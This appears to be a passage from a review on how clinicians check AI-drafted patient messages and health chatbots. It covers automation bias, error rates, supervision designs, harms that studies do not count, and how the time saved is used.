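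In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) timed nine eye surgeons in India as they answered 144 patient questions about cataract surgery. Writing an answer from scratch took 52.0 seconds on average, and working from a GPT-4o draft took 27.9. But the surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts, and those took an average of 50.2 seconds each, about as long as writing without a draft. The other 110 took about 21 seconds each, so nearly all of the time saved came from drafts the surgeons accepted unchanged. One surgeon tells his own patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in a draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

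### A simulation with planted errors

In a 2025 study, Joshua Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients to measure how many doctors would miss. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington reviewed 18 patient messages with AI drafts, editing each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. One had a typo in a drug name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, as if the child had a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 doctors caught that error.

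PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts. Each of the four errors got past at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 80% that they reduced mental workload.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have changed something else in the draft and left the error in. The share of drafts that clinicians edit therefore doesn't prove that they read the drafts carefully.

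The sample was small, with only one of 20 doctors correcting every error, so the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 0.1% to 25%. The choice of errors probably matters more than the sample size, because an average over four drafts depends heavily on which four the researchers picked. Two of the errors were failures to recognise an emergency, which are easier to miss than a wrong number.

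The error rate was also artificial, at four of 18 drafts (22%). Biro and colleagues suggest that doctors may have checked less carefully because most drafts were fine. If so, doctors would miss a larger share of errors in a real inbox where errors are rarer. But no real patient depended on the answers in the simulation, and doctors may read more carefully when they know the person who will act on the reply.

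### How many errors reach patients

The number of faulty replies that reach patients depends on how often drafts contain errors and how often clinicians miss them:

Errors reaching patients = number of drafts × share with an error × share of those errors missed

If clinicians miss 67% of faulty drafts, and we assume that 5% of drafts are faulty, they would send patients about 33 faulty replies for every 1,000 drafts they use. In the early pilots, clinicians used only about a fifth of the drafts they saw. At that rate, 1,000 drafts shown to clinicians would lead to about seven faulty replies, or fewer if clinicians tend to discard bad drafts.

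Estimates of the draft error rate vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. TechTarget's *Gen AI patient portal messages OK, but need human review* describes a 2024 study at Mass General Brigham in which radiation oncologists assessed GPT-4's replies to 100 invented patient queries. They judged that 7.1% of the replies posed a risk to safety if sent unedited, and 0.6% a risk of death. Most of the dangerous replies did not tell the patient urgently enough to seek care. The researchers considered 58% of the replies fit to send without editing.

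In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a physician at Stanford reviewed 100 real drafts and found errors in 57. Software had already flagged half of these drafts, so 57% is probably too high for ordinary drafts. But even if all 50 flagged drafts had errors, so did at least 7 of the 50 unflagged ones. The study's 59 error types include a lack of empathy, but 54 of the 57 faulty drafts had an error in clinical reasoning. The count does not show how many of these errors could have harmed a patient.

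A better model can change both the share of drafts with errors and the share of those errors that clinicians miss. If the error rate halved to 2.5% and clinicians, now seeing fewer errors, missed 80% of them, 20 faulty replies would get through per 1,000 drafts instead of 33. Falling attention can't cancel out a large improvement in the model, because with an error rate of 3%, patients would receive only 30 faulty replies per 1,000 drafts even if nobody checked them. This argument supports buying the best available model, although it treats all errors as equally serious.

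### Clinicians' own error rate

Clinicians also make mistakes when they write replies themselves. The doctors in Biro's simulation had a draft for every message, so it doesn't show how many of them would have missed the blood clot without one. Drafts make replies safer if a smaller share of the replies sent to patients contain harmful errors than when clinicians write their own. For example, if doctors make a harmful error in 2% of the replies they write themselves and miss 67% of the errors in drafts, then drafts are safer only if fewer than 3% of them contain a harmful error.

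The study of eye surgeons is one of the few that directly compared corrected LLM drafts with answers written from scratch. Two colleagues rated each answer without being told how the surgeon had produced it. Of the answers that surgeons wrote from scratch, 14 of 144 were rated harmful, compared with 7 of 144 when they edited a draft directly and 5 of 144 when they corrected it by giving the LLM instructions. Answers in both draft conditions also scored significantly better for accuracy and completeness.

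These figures favour drafts, but the raters could probably guess which answers had started as drafts, because answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters and edited ones 335. The questions were also general ones about cataract surgery, such as whether to rest afterwards, so neither the surgeons nor the LLM needed a patient's record. In a real inbox, many errors come from missing facts about the patient. The surgeons also knew that the patients were not waiting for their answers, so they may have written less than usual.

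*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports similar results. Researchers audited 50 LLM drafts and found six omissions. Of 36 notes that physicians had written by hand for the same cases, 21 (58%) left out the same item. The omitted details were therefore probably not very important, and judging the LLM against a perfect note would have made it look worse than the physicians. The drafts also contained one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, but the least experienced one left it in.

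### Why careful people miss errors

Automation bias was known long before LLMs. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation and describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A diagnosis from a mammogram is harder to check than a message about an appointment, so the size of the drop doesn't carry over to drafts.

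People also defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is a problem for drafts that mention facts from the record. Cao and colleagues needed a physician to check the source documents and the dates to confirm that one clear, specific draft had used information recorded after the patient wrote. Few clinicians would do this for an ordinary message.

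Review works much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of voice tools for clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians who check such notes have usually taken part in the conversation, so they know what the patient said. The errors were also so common that readers would expect to find some. In simulations of similar tools, clinicians spent a mean of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note.

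Polished text can reduce editing without reducing errors. Becker's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports on a pilot of AI summaries of hospital stays, covering 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's text than of physicians' summaries, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI's. A hospital that measured only editing would have concluded that the AI's summaries were better. The PreA trial, by contrast, found no sign of automation bias in doctors' notes.

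Reviewers remain responsible for the errors they miss. OncoDaily's *Rural Cancer Care* describes a perspective in the journal NEJM AI in which Ohde, Rost and Overgaard of the Mayo Clinic argue that keeping a human in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard, because it burdens clinicians with mental effort and shifts accountability onto them. They want hospitals and others to share the responsibility.

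### Live supervision of AMIE

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how physicians watched every conversation between patients and Google's AMIE as it happened. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients at one Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Each patient shared their screen on a video call, and a physician read along with camera and microphone off. The physician had to stop the chat if there was an immediate concern about harm to anyone, if AMIE seriously distressed the patient, if its answers might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After the chat, the physician corrected any mistakes with the patient.

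None of the physicians stopped a chat, but they stepped in with remarks three times. They once asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and once corrected AMIE for placing a past operation in the future.

The physicians stopped none of the 100 chats, but by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 3%. At that rate, about 44 chats would have needed stopping if patients had used AMIE for all 1,452 urgent care visits the clinic scheduled during the study. The 3% limit assumes that the physicians noticed every problem. If they noticed only a third, as Biro's doctors did, the limit would be 9%. The study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints, and clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, so a broader group would probably need more stops. Patients also knew that someone was watching,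 which may have made them behave more carefully.

This supervision took far more staff time than AMIE could have saved, because one physician watched the whole chat and another saw the patient later. Supervisors also had to help patients log in and share their screens, and older patients often needed long sessions because they typed slowly or had long medication lists. Patients could not take part on a phone. Of the 114 patients who began, 14 did not complete a usable chat, mostly because of technical problems or departures from the study's procedure.

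Doctors did not always read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit. They returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits and had read one or the other before 44 of those 60 (73%). If they read neither before the 38 visits without surveys, the share would be 45%. Research staff emailed the transcripts because AMIE was not connected to the EHR, and they sometimes arrived too late. Some doctors also disliked having to prepare for the same patient twice. Connecting the system to the EHR would fix much of this, but an intake agent saves no time in a visit if the doctor hasn't read its report.

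### Comparing ways to check

Live supervision can be lighter than this. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health. A physician must rate its replies within 15 minutes. Staff monitor all responses from Therabot, a mental health chatbot, and contact patients after an inappropriate one. With either chatbot, a patient can read a wrong answer before anyone corrects it, but the correction comes within minutes or hours instead of weeks.

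Another design withholds the risky part of the answer until a doctor approves it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a version of AMIE that took the patient's history but left all individual advice to a supervising doctor, who reviewed the case afterwards. The supervising doctors strongly preferred its consultations to those of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors working under the same rule. The consultations were simulated text chats, a format unfamiliar to the human clinicians. The doctor's review still takes time, but it covers only the advice.

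Sample audits take the least clinician time. In a two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians checked 356 of 7,545 AI-written notes (4.7%) for wrongly included material, omissions, invented content and bias. They rated each error by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it.

With uncertainty-based escalation, a person reviews only the doubtful cases. The list of hesitant phrases used to flag the Shenzhen reception chatbot's answers missed some problem answers, and a model's own confidence may not be a much better signal. In the Boston study, AMIE's confidence rose during the conversation whether or not its diagnosis was right.

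The Stanford team tried using a second LLM to check the drafts. For each new message, software finds up to five similar past messages to the same physician or department, along with the clinicians' replies. The LLM reads these with the patient's message, the draft and data from the record, then checks whether the draft contains an error and, if so, which of the 59 listed types it is. Its labels matched the physician's exactly for 50 of 100 drafts when it had the past replies and 33 when it didn't. It flagged 307 of 1,570 drafts, about a fifth.

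Of the 100 drafts the physician reviewed, the checker flagged 36 and the physician found 57 faulty. The checker missed at least 21 of the 57 faulty drafts (37%). It probably misses a larger share in ordinary use, because flagged drafts were more common in this sample than in the inbox. It also raised false alarms, and about 40% of its labels for broad categories of error were wrong. Staff tend to start ignoring alarms when many are false.

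The table applies these figures to 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are faulty. The assumed times are 40 seconds for a quick read, 2 minutes for a careful check against the record and 10 minutes for a live chat. Staff doing a quick read miss 67% of errors, as in Biro's simulation. Drafts that the second LLM does not flag go straight to the patient.

| Arrangement | Staff time | Faulty answers stopped | Faulty answers that reach patients |
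|---|---|---|---|
| Quick read of every draft | 11 hours | 17 | 33 |
| Careful check of every draft | 33 hours | Probably more than 17 | Probably fewer than 33 |
| Audit of 1 in 20 after sending | 1.7 hours | 0 | 50 (the audit finds 2 or 3) |
| Careful check of the fifth that a second LLM flags | 6.7 hours | At most 32 | At least 18 |
| Live supervision of every chat | 167 hours | Unknown | Unknown |

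If each draft saves 90 seconds of typing, 1,000 drafts save 25 hours. Carefully checking every draft takes longer than that, so it loses time overall. Checking only the flagged drafts looks best in the table, where the figure of 32 assumes that staff catch every error in the drafts they check. If they caught only a third, they would stop about 11 faulty answers and 39 would reach patients. The table also treats all errors as equally serious. A clinic could reasonably send routine booking replies unchecked and use the time saved to check messages about symptoms and drugs.

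The cost also depends on who does the checking. Sharma and colleagues suggest that trained nurse educators or patient counsellors could check answers first and pass risky or unclear ones to doctors. This would free doctors' time, though the hospital would still have to pay the checkers.

### Helping reviewers catch more

Training alone does not seem to be enough for physicians to catch AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who got correct suggestions. About 70% of physicians in each group consulted it. The trained physicians still missed many of the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it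 can't show whether the course helped.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested on-screen warnings in a randomised trial of 72 AI-trained physicians. The physicians assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained serious planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average rating of three LLMs from different model families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

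The warning's true effect could be anywhere from barely useful to large. The physicians were diagnosing invented cases instead of checking messages, and half of the recommendations were wrong, so the warning had far more chances to help than it would have in an inbox. The score also does not show how many errors each physician caught. Still, the warning has the practical advantage of directing clinicians' attention to particular answers, without requiring them to read everything more slowly.

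Approval from the models might also make clinicians check less, which would be harmful if all the models made the same mistake. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a study of answers to patients' questions about surgery, warns that an AI system can repeat the errors of another system it evaluates. Using models from different families should reduce this risk but may not remove it, because they learn from much of the same text.

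After its pilot, NYU Langone linked every fact in an AI summary to the note it came from. The links make wrong facts quicker to check, but they don't help clinicians notice a symptom that the summary left out. Explanations written by the model are less promising. Studies cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* found that they don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

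A hospital could also measure how many errors its clinicians miss on a normal working day by occasionally putting a faulty draft message to an invented patient into the inbox and blocking it from being sent. This would take a little staff time. Clinicians would need to know in advance that the tests happen, which might make them read more carefully.

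## Harms that most studies do not count

A clinic could plant faulty drafts in an inbox to measure how many wrong answers its staff miss, but this would not show what happens to the patients who receive them. The test would also not detect harms that occur without a wrong answer, such as when the agent never asks a question it should have or a patient gives up on the chat. Most studies of health chatbots do not look for these omissions or abandoned chats.

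### What studies report

Trials record harm as adverse events. The trial-planning guidance *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* defines these as unwanted occurrences during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused them. Twelve of the 14 trials reviewed in *Patient Engagement with Conversational Agents in Health Applications 2016–2022* reported nothing about harms. One of the 15 chatbot studies in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbots for Promoting Health Behavioral Changes* reported on safety.

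Most of those tools are older than today's LLMs, but studies of newer ones have not done much better. None of the studies reviewed in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* defined what would count as an adverse event, and only two formally monitored for them, although a bad reply can be especially dangerous in mental health care. Three of the eight studies in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* did not report on safety risks.

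Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, checked 74 reports of randomised trials, nearly all of LLMs, against the 2020 CONSORT-AI checklist. One item asks researchers to describe the tool's errors or explain why they did not look for them, and 27 reports fully met it. All 23 reports on tools for clinicians explained how the output fed into care, but only 6 of the 38 on tools for patients and other lay users did. This explanation matters more for the second group of tools, because patients are less able than clinicians to recognise a strange answer.

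Small trials would miss most harms even if they reported every harm they observed. The median trial in the review by Ko and colleagues had 100 participants. If 50 of them used the tool and none came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, guidance on reporting trials, recommends reporting all adverse events but notes that randomised trials cannot detect differences in rare ones.

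Pooling studies reduces the uncertainty about harm only a little. *The impact of patient-facing digital health interventions on patient safety outcomes* combined six meta-analyses of many kinds of digital tools, with 3,460 participants. Patients who used the tools had 0.94 times the risk of an adverse event (confidence interval 0.66 to 1.34), so the tools might prevent about a third of adverse events or cause about a third more. The estimate includes only studies that counted adverse events.

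### What the reporting guidelines ask for

*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, a checklist of 12 items and 39 subitems. The subitems cover whether researchers assessed responses for harm, bias or misleading content, and how they protected patients' data. CHART is for studies in which researchers put questions to a chatbot and grade the answers. It does not apply to randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time, which are the designs that could show harm to patients. Huo and colleagues plan extensions for other designs.

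A study can therefore follow CHART without involving a patient. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* did this. Its main outcome was patient-facing safety, but its findings are not evidence about what happens to patients. Researchers can also fill in the item on harm as a formality. *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) illustrates the checklist with an invented study of advice on appendicitis. In one entry, surgeons judge that a wrong answer could have caused considerable harm, but in the next, the researchers state that they found no responses that might harm patients.

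In a San Diego test of an assistant that explains test results, Tai-Seale and colleagues checked some early answers for accuracy, but they did not log the assistant's answers or systematically review them for errors or unsafe recommendations. Patients were asking about their own results, so a wrong answer could have mattered. Of the 211 people who consented, 80 did not complete the survey. Of the 130 who rated how likely they were to recommend the assistant, 23 gave it 6 out of 10 or less, and without a log nobody can check whether those 23 had received a wrong answer.

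Researchers can count these harms if they plan for it. *A WeChat-based, expert knowledge-constrained artificial intelligence health education intervention*, the protocol for a trial with surgical patients, lists events to watch for, including misunderstood information, increased anxiety, wrong self-care and delayed consultation. The team will record each event within 24 hours of learning of it and can suspend part of the system. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial of a tool that advises clinicians, experts reviewed 1,000 of the LLM's outputs and judged 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 plainly so. A clinic that keeps its agent's conversations could have experts review them in the same way.

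How researchers ask about harms also affects how many they count. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* distinguishes harms that researchers actively look for from those that participants happen to mention. Patients are unlikely to mention a wrong answer if they never found out it was wrong.

### Harms seen in real patients

Almost all documented cases of harm involve public chatbots rather than agents run by a health service. Reiter (2026), in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, points out that manufacturers in many countries must report harmful incidents with medicines and devices, but no comparable duty exists for chatbots. The best count he found comes from Danish psychiatric notes written between September 2022 and June 2025. They contained 38 cases, less than 0.1% of the service's patients, in which a chatbot had caused harm, for example by reinforcing delusions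 or mania. The true number is probably higher, because clinicians can record chatbot use only if it comes up.

Weaker sources suggest larger or more dramatic harms. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* collected 36 cases from news articles, but most of the cases lack clinical verification. *From model failure to system harm* cites 266 US reports on devices that use machine learning, of which 16% described actual harm. These reports cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm, because nobody knows how often people used the devices. They would also leave out most of the agents described here, because those agents have reached patients without FDA review.

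In a case close to the uses in this field, the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew a chatbot from its helpline after the chatbot began to recommend limiting calories, according to *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health*. This advice would be ordinary for many callers, but it could make an eating disorder worse.

The table separates harms that researchers have observed from those they only suspect, and gives a way to count each.

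| Harm | Strength of the evidence | How a trial could count it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions never asked | Observed with simulated patients | A clinician interviews a random sample again and counts new facts that change care |
| Lost clues in voice or manner | Reported by nurses who worked with typed forms | Nurses listen to recorded calls and mark what the transcript lacks |
| False reassurance or delay | Observed with public chatbots; only simulated for clinic agents | Staff ring a random sample two days later and check emergency records |
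| Work moved to patients | Measured in one trial | Software logs patients' minutes, including abandoned chats |
| Worse service for some groups | Exclusions documented; worse outcomes mostly suspected | Researchers report results by language, literacy and age, and follow people who cannot use the agent |
| Lost trust after disclosure | Small drop in satisfaction | Researchers randomise the disclosure and track what patients do next |
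| Loss of privacy | Suspected | Auditors check who opened transcripts, and researchers ask patients what they withheld |
| Clinicians' loss of skill | Suspected | Clinicians answer a standard set of cases without the tool every year |

### Questions never asked and clues never heard

Checking an agent's statements for errors does not show whether it failed to ask a necessary question. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* includes a test case that looks like a pulled muscle. The patient has swelling in one leg, has just finished a long ride and uses birth control, which together suggest a blood clot. An agent that recommends stretching and massage might say nothing false about muscle strains and still leave the patient in danger. The study's scoring guide gives 2 points to an agent that obtains the minimum facts needed for a decision, and none to one that gives specific advice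 before it knows enough of the patient's history.

Other simulations show the same weakness. In a worked example from *AIPatient Arena* (2026), a simulated consultation scored 4.5 for interviewing skill but 2.0 for information coverage, partly because the model never asked about allergies. A chatbot tested in *Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation of a Patient-Facing Social Determinants of Health* recorded alcohol use only if the simulated patient stated it outright. The developers left detailed questions to clinicians, which is sensible as long as the clinician knows which questions remain unanswered.

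Education agents can also leave out information. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao for pediatric IgA vasculitis* assessed the chatbots' answers for parents about this inflammation of the small blood vessels. It found no invented facts but found clinically relevant omissions, which a study that counted only hallucinations would have missed.

How often such gaps harm real patients is unknown, and clinicians leave gaps too. Thawinwisan and colleagues cite several studies that found a persistent difference between what patients report and what doctors write down. In *Performance of artificial intelligence in the collection of patient history*, an AI tool recorded more of patients' histories than GPs did, especially allergies and family history. The GPs considered much of the extra material unnecessary, such as an old ankle sprain, and would not recommend the tool because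 sifting through it took time.

Nurses also pick up information that patients don't put into words. Rydell, Jakobsson and Stjernswärd (2025) interviewed six nurses about patients who wrote in instead of phoning, for *Nurses’ experiences of text-based digital triage at primary healthcare centres in Sweden*. The nurses described losing their "clinical ear", or what they learned from a patient's breathing, coughing, tone and expressions of pain.

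The lost clues caused both uncertainty and needless alarm. People with blocked noses ticked "breathing difficulties" on the form, so nurses had to ask about their breathing. One nurse read a description of abdominal pain as urgent and booked a same-day emergency appointment, but the patient did not reply until several days later.

These impressions come from interviews with six people in 2019 and 2020, and they concern typed forms rather than LLM agents. Unlike a form, an agent could ask a follow-up question. A voice agent also receives the patient's speech, but if it works from a transcript, as Polaris mostly does, it loses any sign of breathlessness when the speech is transcribed. On the other hand, Rydell and colleagues report that nurses gained photographs of wounds and rashes, which a telephone call cannot provide.

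Human calls are not always attentive. In *Exploring two-step and one-step urgent care telephone triage*, patients described the first, non-clinical stage of the UK's NHS 111 line as scripted and repetitive, and one compared it to talking to a computer. They found clinicians more natural, even when the clinicians used set questions. Patients would lose less if an agent replaced the scripted stage than if it replaced the clinician.

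### False reassurance

A patient who wrongly believes that a symptom is harmless does not call the clinic. In the clinic's workload figures, that missing call is indistinguishable from one that the agent made unnecessary. A study that measures only calls and messages can therefore count this harm as a reduction in workload.

Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, measured how often an agent makes this mistake. The agent comes from Verily, a US health technology company, and runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. It questioned simulated patients in 772 synthetic cases, then recommended immediate care, a non-urgent appointment or self-care. Doctors who had not seen its recommendations decided the right level of care for each case. The company set the acceptable error rates beforehand.

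| Error | Rate | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent case given too little care | 28 of 406 (6.9%) | Below 5% |
| Non-urgent case given too little care | 56 of 305 (18.4%) | Below 15% |
| Case given too much care | 40 of 364 (11.0%) | Below 30% |

The agent met neither limit on too little care but easily met the limit on too much. The developers could probably make it more cautious and still meet that limit, although every unneeded referral takes up somebody's time.

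More than half the cases were urgent, a far higher share than normal. If 20 of 1,000 patients had an urgent problem and the error rates stayed the same, the agent would give too little care to one or two patients and too much to about 108 others. A clinic would notice the excess care within days but might never learn about the patients who got too little.

Evidence from real patients again comes from public chatbots. Ruani's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist* describes a man who asked ChatGPT for a substitute for table salt and was told to try sodium bromide. Weeks later he was in hospital with bromide poisoning. When his clinicians repeated the question, ChatGPT suggested bromide again without a warning. An agent that answered only from a hospital's approved documents would be much less likely to make this mistake.

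Nurses on the telephone also misjudge cases. *The telephone nursing dialogue process* lists Swedish studies of malpractice claims in telephone nursing and of threats to safety in 121 nurses' calls. For many questions, though, patients who didn't use an agent would have no nurse to ask. Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard* reports OpenAI's figure that more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, ranked the misuse of such chatbots as the leading health technology hazard of 2026.

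When Maria sees a potassium result flagged in red at nine in the evening, she might well ask a public chatbot. The clinic's agent is probably safer because it has her medication list and can pass her question to a nurse. A fair trial would compare the agent with what patients actually do at that hour.

### Work moved to patients

Intake agents save doctors time partly by having patients type. In the PreA trial, 1,380 people spent roughly 80 hours in total on the chat. Their consultations were about 29 hours shorter in total, but doctors spent about 4 hours reading PreA's reports. Basu describes the saving as partly a shift of effort onto patients, and adds that a tool promoted as improving access requires poorer patients to do more of the work.

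The time patients spend is the best documented of the uncounted harms, but for many patients it is small. PreA's users were already in a waiting room. The burden is larger when patients have to set aside time at home, type slowly, or answer the same questions again because the doctor did not read the summary. Brodeur and colleagues first offered patients in Boston $25 to chat with AMIE, complete surveys and join a supervised video call, and raised the payment to $50 when recruitment was slow. The payment was not for the chat alone, but a clinic that offers the chat unpaid still should not assume that most patients will accept.

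Usual care also takes up patients' time, through forms, telephone queues and trips to ask brief questions. An agent that answers at once could save a patient an hour on hold. Trials rarely record how much time patients spend on either the agent or usual care, so most cannot show whether agents save patients time overall.

### Who gets worse service

Many of the studies described so far left out the people who would probably find an agent hardest to use.

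| Study | Who could not take part |
|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues, visit preparation in Boston | Patients whose main language was not English, who had no portal account or only a mobile phone, who were pregnant, or whose complaint concerned mental health |
| Tai-Seale and colleagues, test results in San Diego | People without a portal account |
| Reception trial in Shenzhen | Anyone under 20 or over 60 |
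| Calls before heart procedures at Mount Sinai | Patients who needed an interpreter or a relative's help |
| Osteoporosis teaching in Zhanjiang | Anyone unable or unwilling to use a smartphone |
| Talks before prostate surgery in Shanghai | Men with a history of diagnosed depression, anxiety disorder or insomnia |

Excluding people changes what a trial can find, though some exclusions were prudent. AMIE had never been tested on psychiatric complaints, even in simulations, and the ethics board required the Boston team to exclude pregnant patients.

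Suppose that 90% of patients understand their medicines after a nurse's call. With an agent instead, 93% understand among the 80% of patients who are comfortable with it, but only 75% understand among the other 20%. Across all patients, 89.4% understand, so a trial that included everyone would probably find no significant difference. A trial that excluded the 20% would find the agent three points better than the nurse. Neither average would show that one patient in five gets a much worse service from the agent than from the nurse.

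Direct evidence of such a gap is scarce, although speech recognition works worse in some languages. *When Patients Cut In* (2026) suggests that agents that handle interruptions badly may fail anxious patients and those with low health literacy most often. The study could not test this because its simulated patients all had the same default personality.

Basu worries about a two-tier service in which poor patients mainly talk to an algorithm while richer ones keep their time with a clinician. The PreA results do not show this yet. Patients overall reported a significant gain in how attentive their doctor seemed, but higher-income patients did not. Basu reads this as an early warning, but if the difference is real, it suggests that poorer patients benefited more.

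Agents could also narrow existing gaps. *Factors affecting communication during telephone triage in medical call centres* lists communication barriers among the problems of telephone lines staffed by people. In Hippocratic AI's calls about bowel cancer screening, Spanish speakers agreed to the test more often than English speakers. An agent that speaks a patient's language and is available at any hour may be better for that patient than a nurse who doesn't speak it.

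Testing for a language gap can take little work. *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* put the same 25 questions to four models in two languages. A hospital could do this with its own agent before launch, though patients' real questions will be messier than a prepared list.

### Trust, privacy and skill

Patients may value a reply partly because they think their doctor wrote it. Telling them that software helped draft a message can slightly lower their satisfaction with it. Satisfaction scores may understate the harm, because they don't measure whether patients then disclose less or ignore good advice.

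Patients can also come to view AI more favourably after talking to an openly artificial agent, as Brodeur and colleagues found with AMIE. However, those patients had volunteered, and each had a doctor on the call afterwards to correct mistakes, which would reassure most people. Not disclosing the software would avoid the small drop in satisfaction but risks a larger loss of trust if patients find out later. Usual care is not fully open about authorship either, since doctors sometimes sign letters written by junior colleagues or generated from templates.

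Checking for other harms puts patients' privacy at risk. To find omissions and false reassurance, a clinic has to keep whole conversations, which contain more than a form would, including things patients mention in passing about drinking, money or family. The risk of a leak grows with the number of staff and vendors who can read the conversations. Trials of these agents do not usually count privacy breaches, so the lack of reported leaks is weak evidence that none occurred.

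Clinics again compare somewhat favourably with what patients do now. Tai-Seale and colleagues note that people who paste their results into outside chatbots face privacy risks too. According to Reiter, data on how people use public chatbots goes only to the vendors, who treat it as commercially sensitive. A hospital can at least limit access, delete transcripts after a fixed period and give researchers anonymised samples.

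Clinicians' loss of skill is the least tested of these harms. A junior nurse who answers fifty simple questions about wound care learns what normal recovery sounds like, and can then recognise when a recovery isn't normal. If an agent answers the simple questions, the nurse sees only the hard cases and has less to compare them with. Checking the agent's drafts might preserve some of this knowledge, but clinicians miss many errors when they review drafts, so they probably learn little from them.

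Rydell and colleagues offer only indirect evidence about skill loss. The nurses they studied did not describe losing skills, but they needed new ones, such as conveying care in writing, and some felt much more at ease talking than typing. The nurses also liked having more time to consult colleagues and think before answering.

LLM agents could improve or worsen clinicians' contact with patients. PreA's users rated their doctors as more attentive even though the visits were shorter, perhaps because the doctors had already read the basics of their cases. Nurses who no longer have to repeat the same explanation could spend longer with a frightened patient, unless the hospital uses the time to see more patients.

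## Where the saved time and money go

Nurses and doctors rarely decide alone how to use the time an agent saves, because managers set how many patients a clinic books and how many staff work each shift. The saved time can go to more visits, longer replies, rest or less evening work, or managers can use it to cut staff. Patients can also use it up by asking more questions. Most of the evidence again comes from AI scribes, because researchers studying them have compared visits and billing as well as clinicians' time.

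### More visits

In the study of five US academic centres, clinicians who adopted a scribe had about half a visit more per week, although no centre required them to book extra patients. Even this small increase could have used much of the time they saved. Adopters averaged 28 visits a week beforehand. If each visit took 30 minutes, they had 14 scheduled hours a week and would have saved about 23 minutes a week in the EHR. Half an extra visit would take about 15 of those minutes, not counting the time to write its note.

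Results differed widely between groups of clinicians. Rotenstein and colleagues found that primary care clinicians saved 25.0 minutes of EHR time per eight scheduled hours, the most of any specialty group, but did not see significantly more patients. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved 39.3 minutes and added nearly two visits a week. Primary care clinicians may have spent the saved time on patients in the room, phone calls or a break, but the study did not track this.

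*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not. Adopters had 0.80 more visits a week, again without being required to see more patients. The analysis adjusted for lasting differences between physicians but could not rule out that some adopted the scribe when they were already planning to see more patients.

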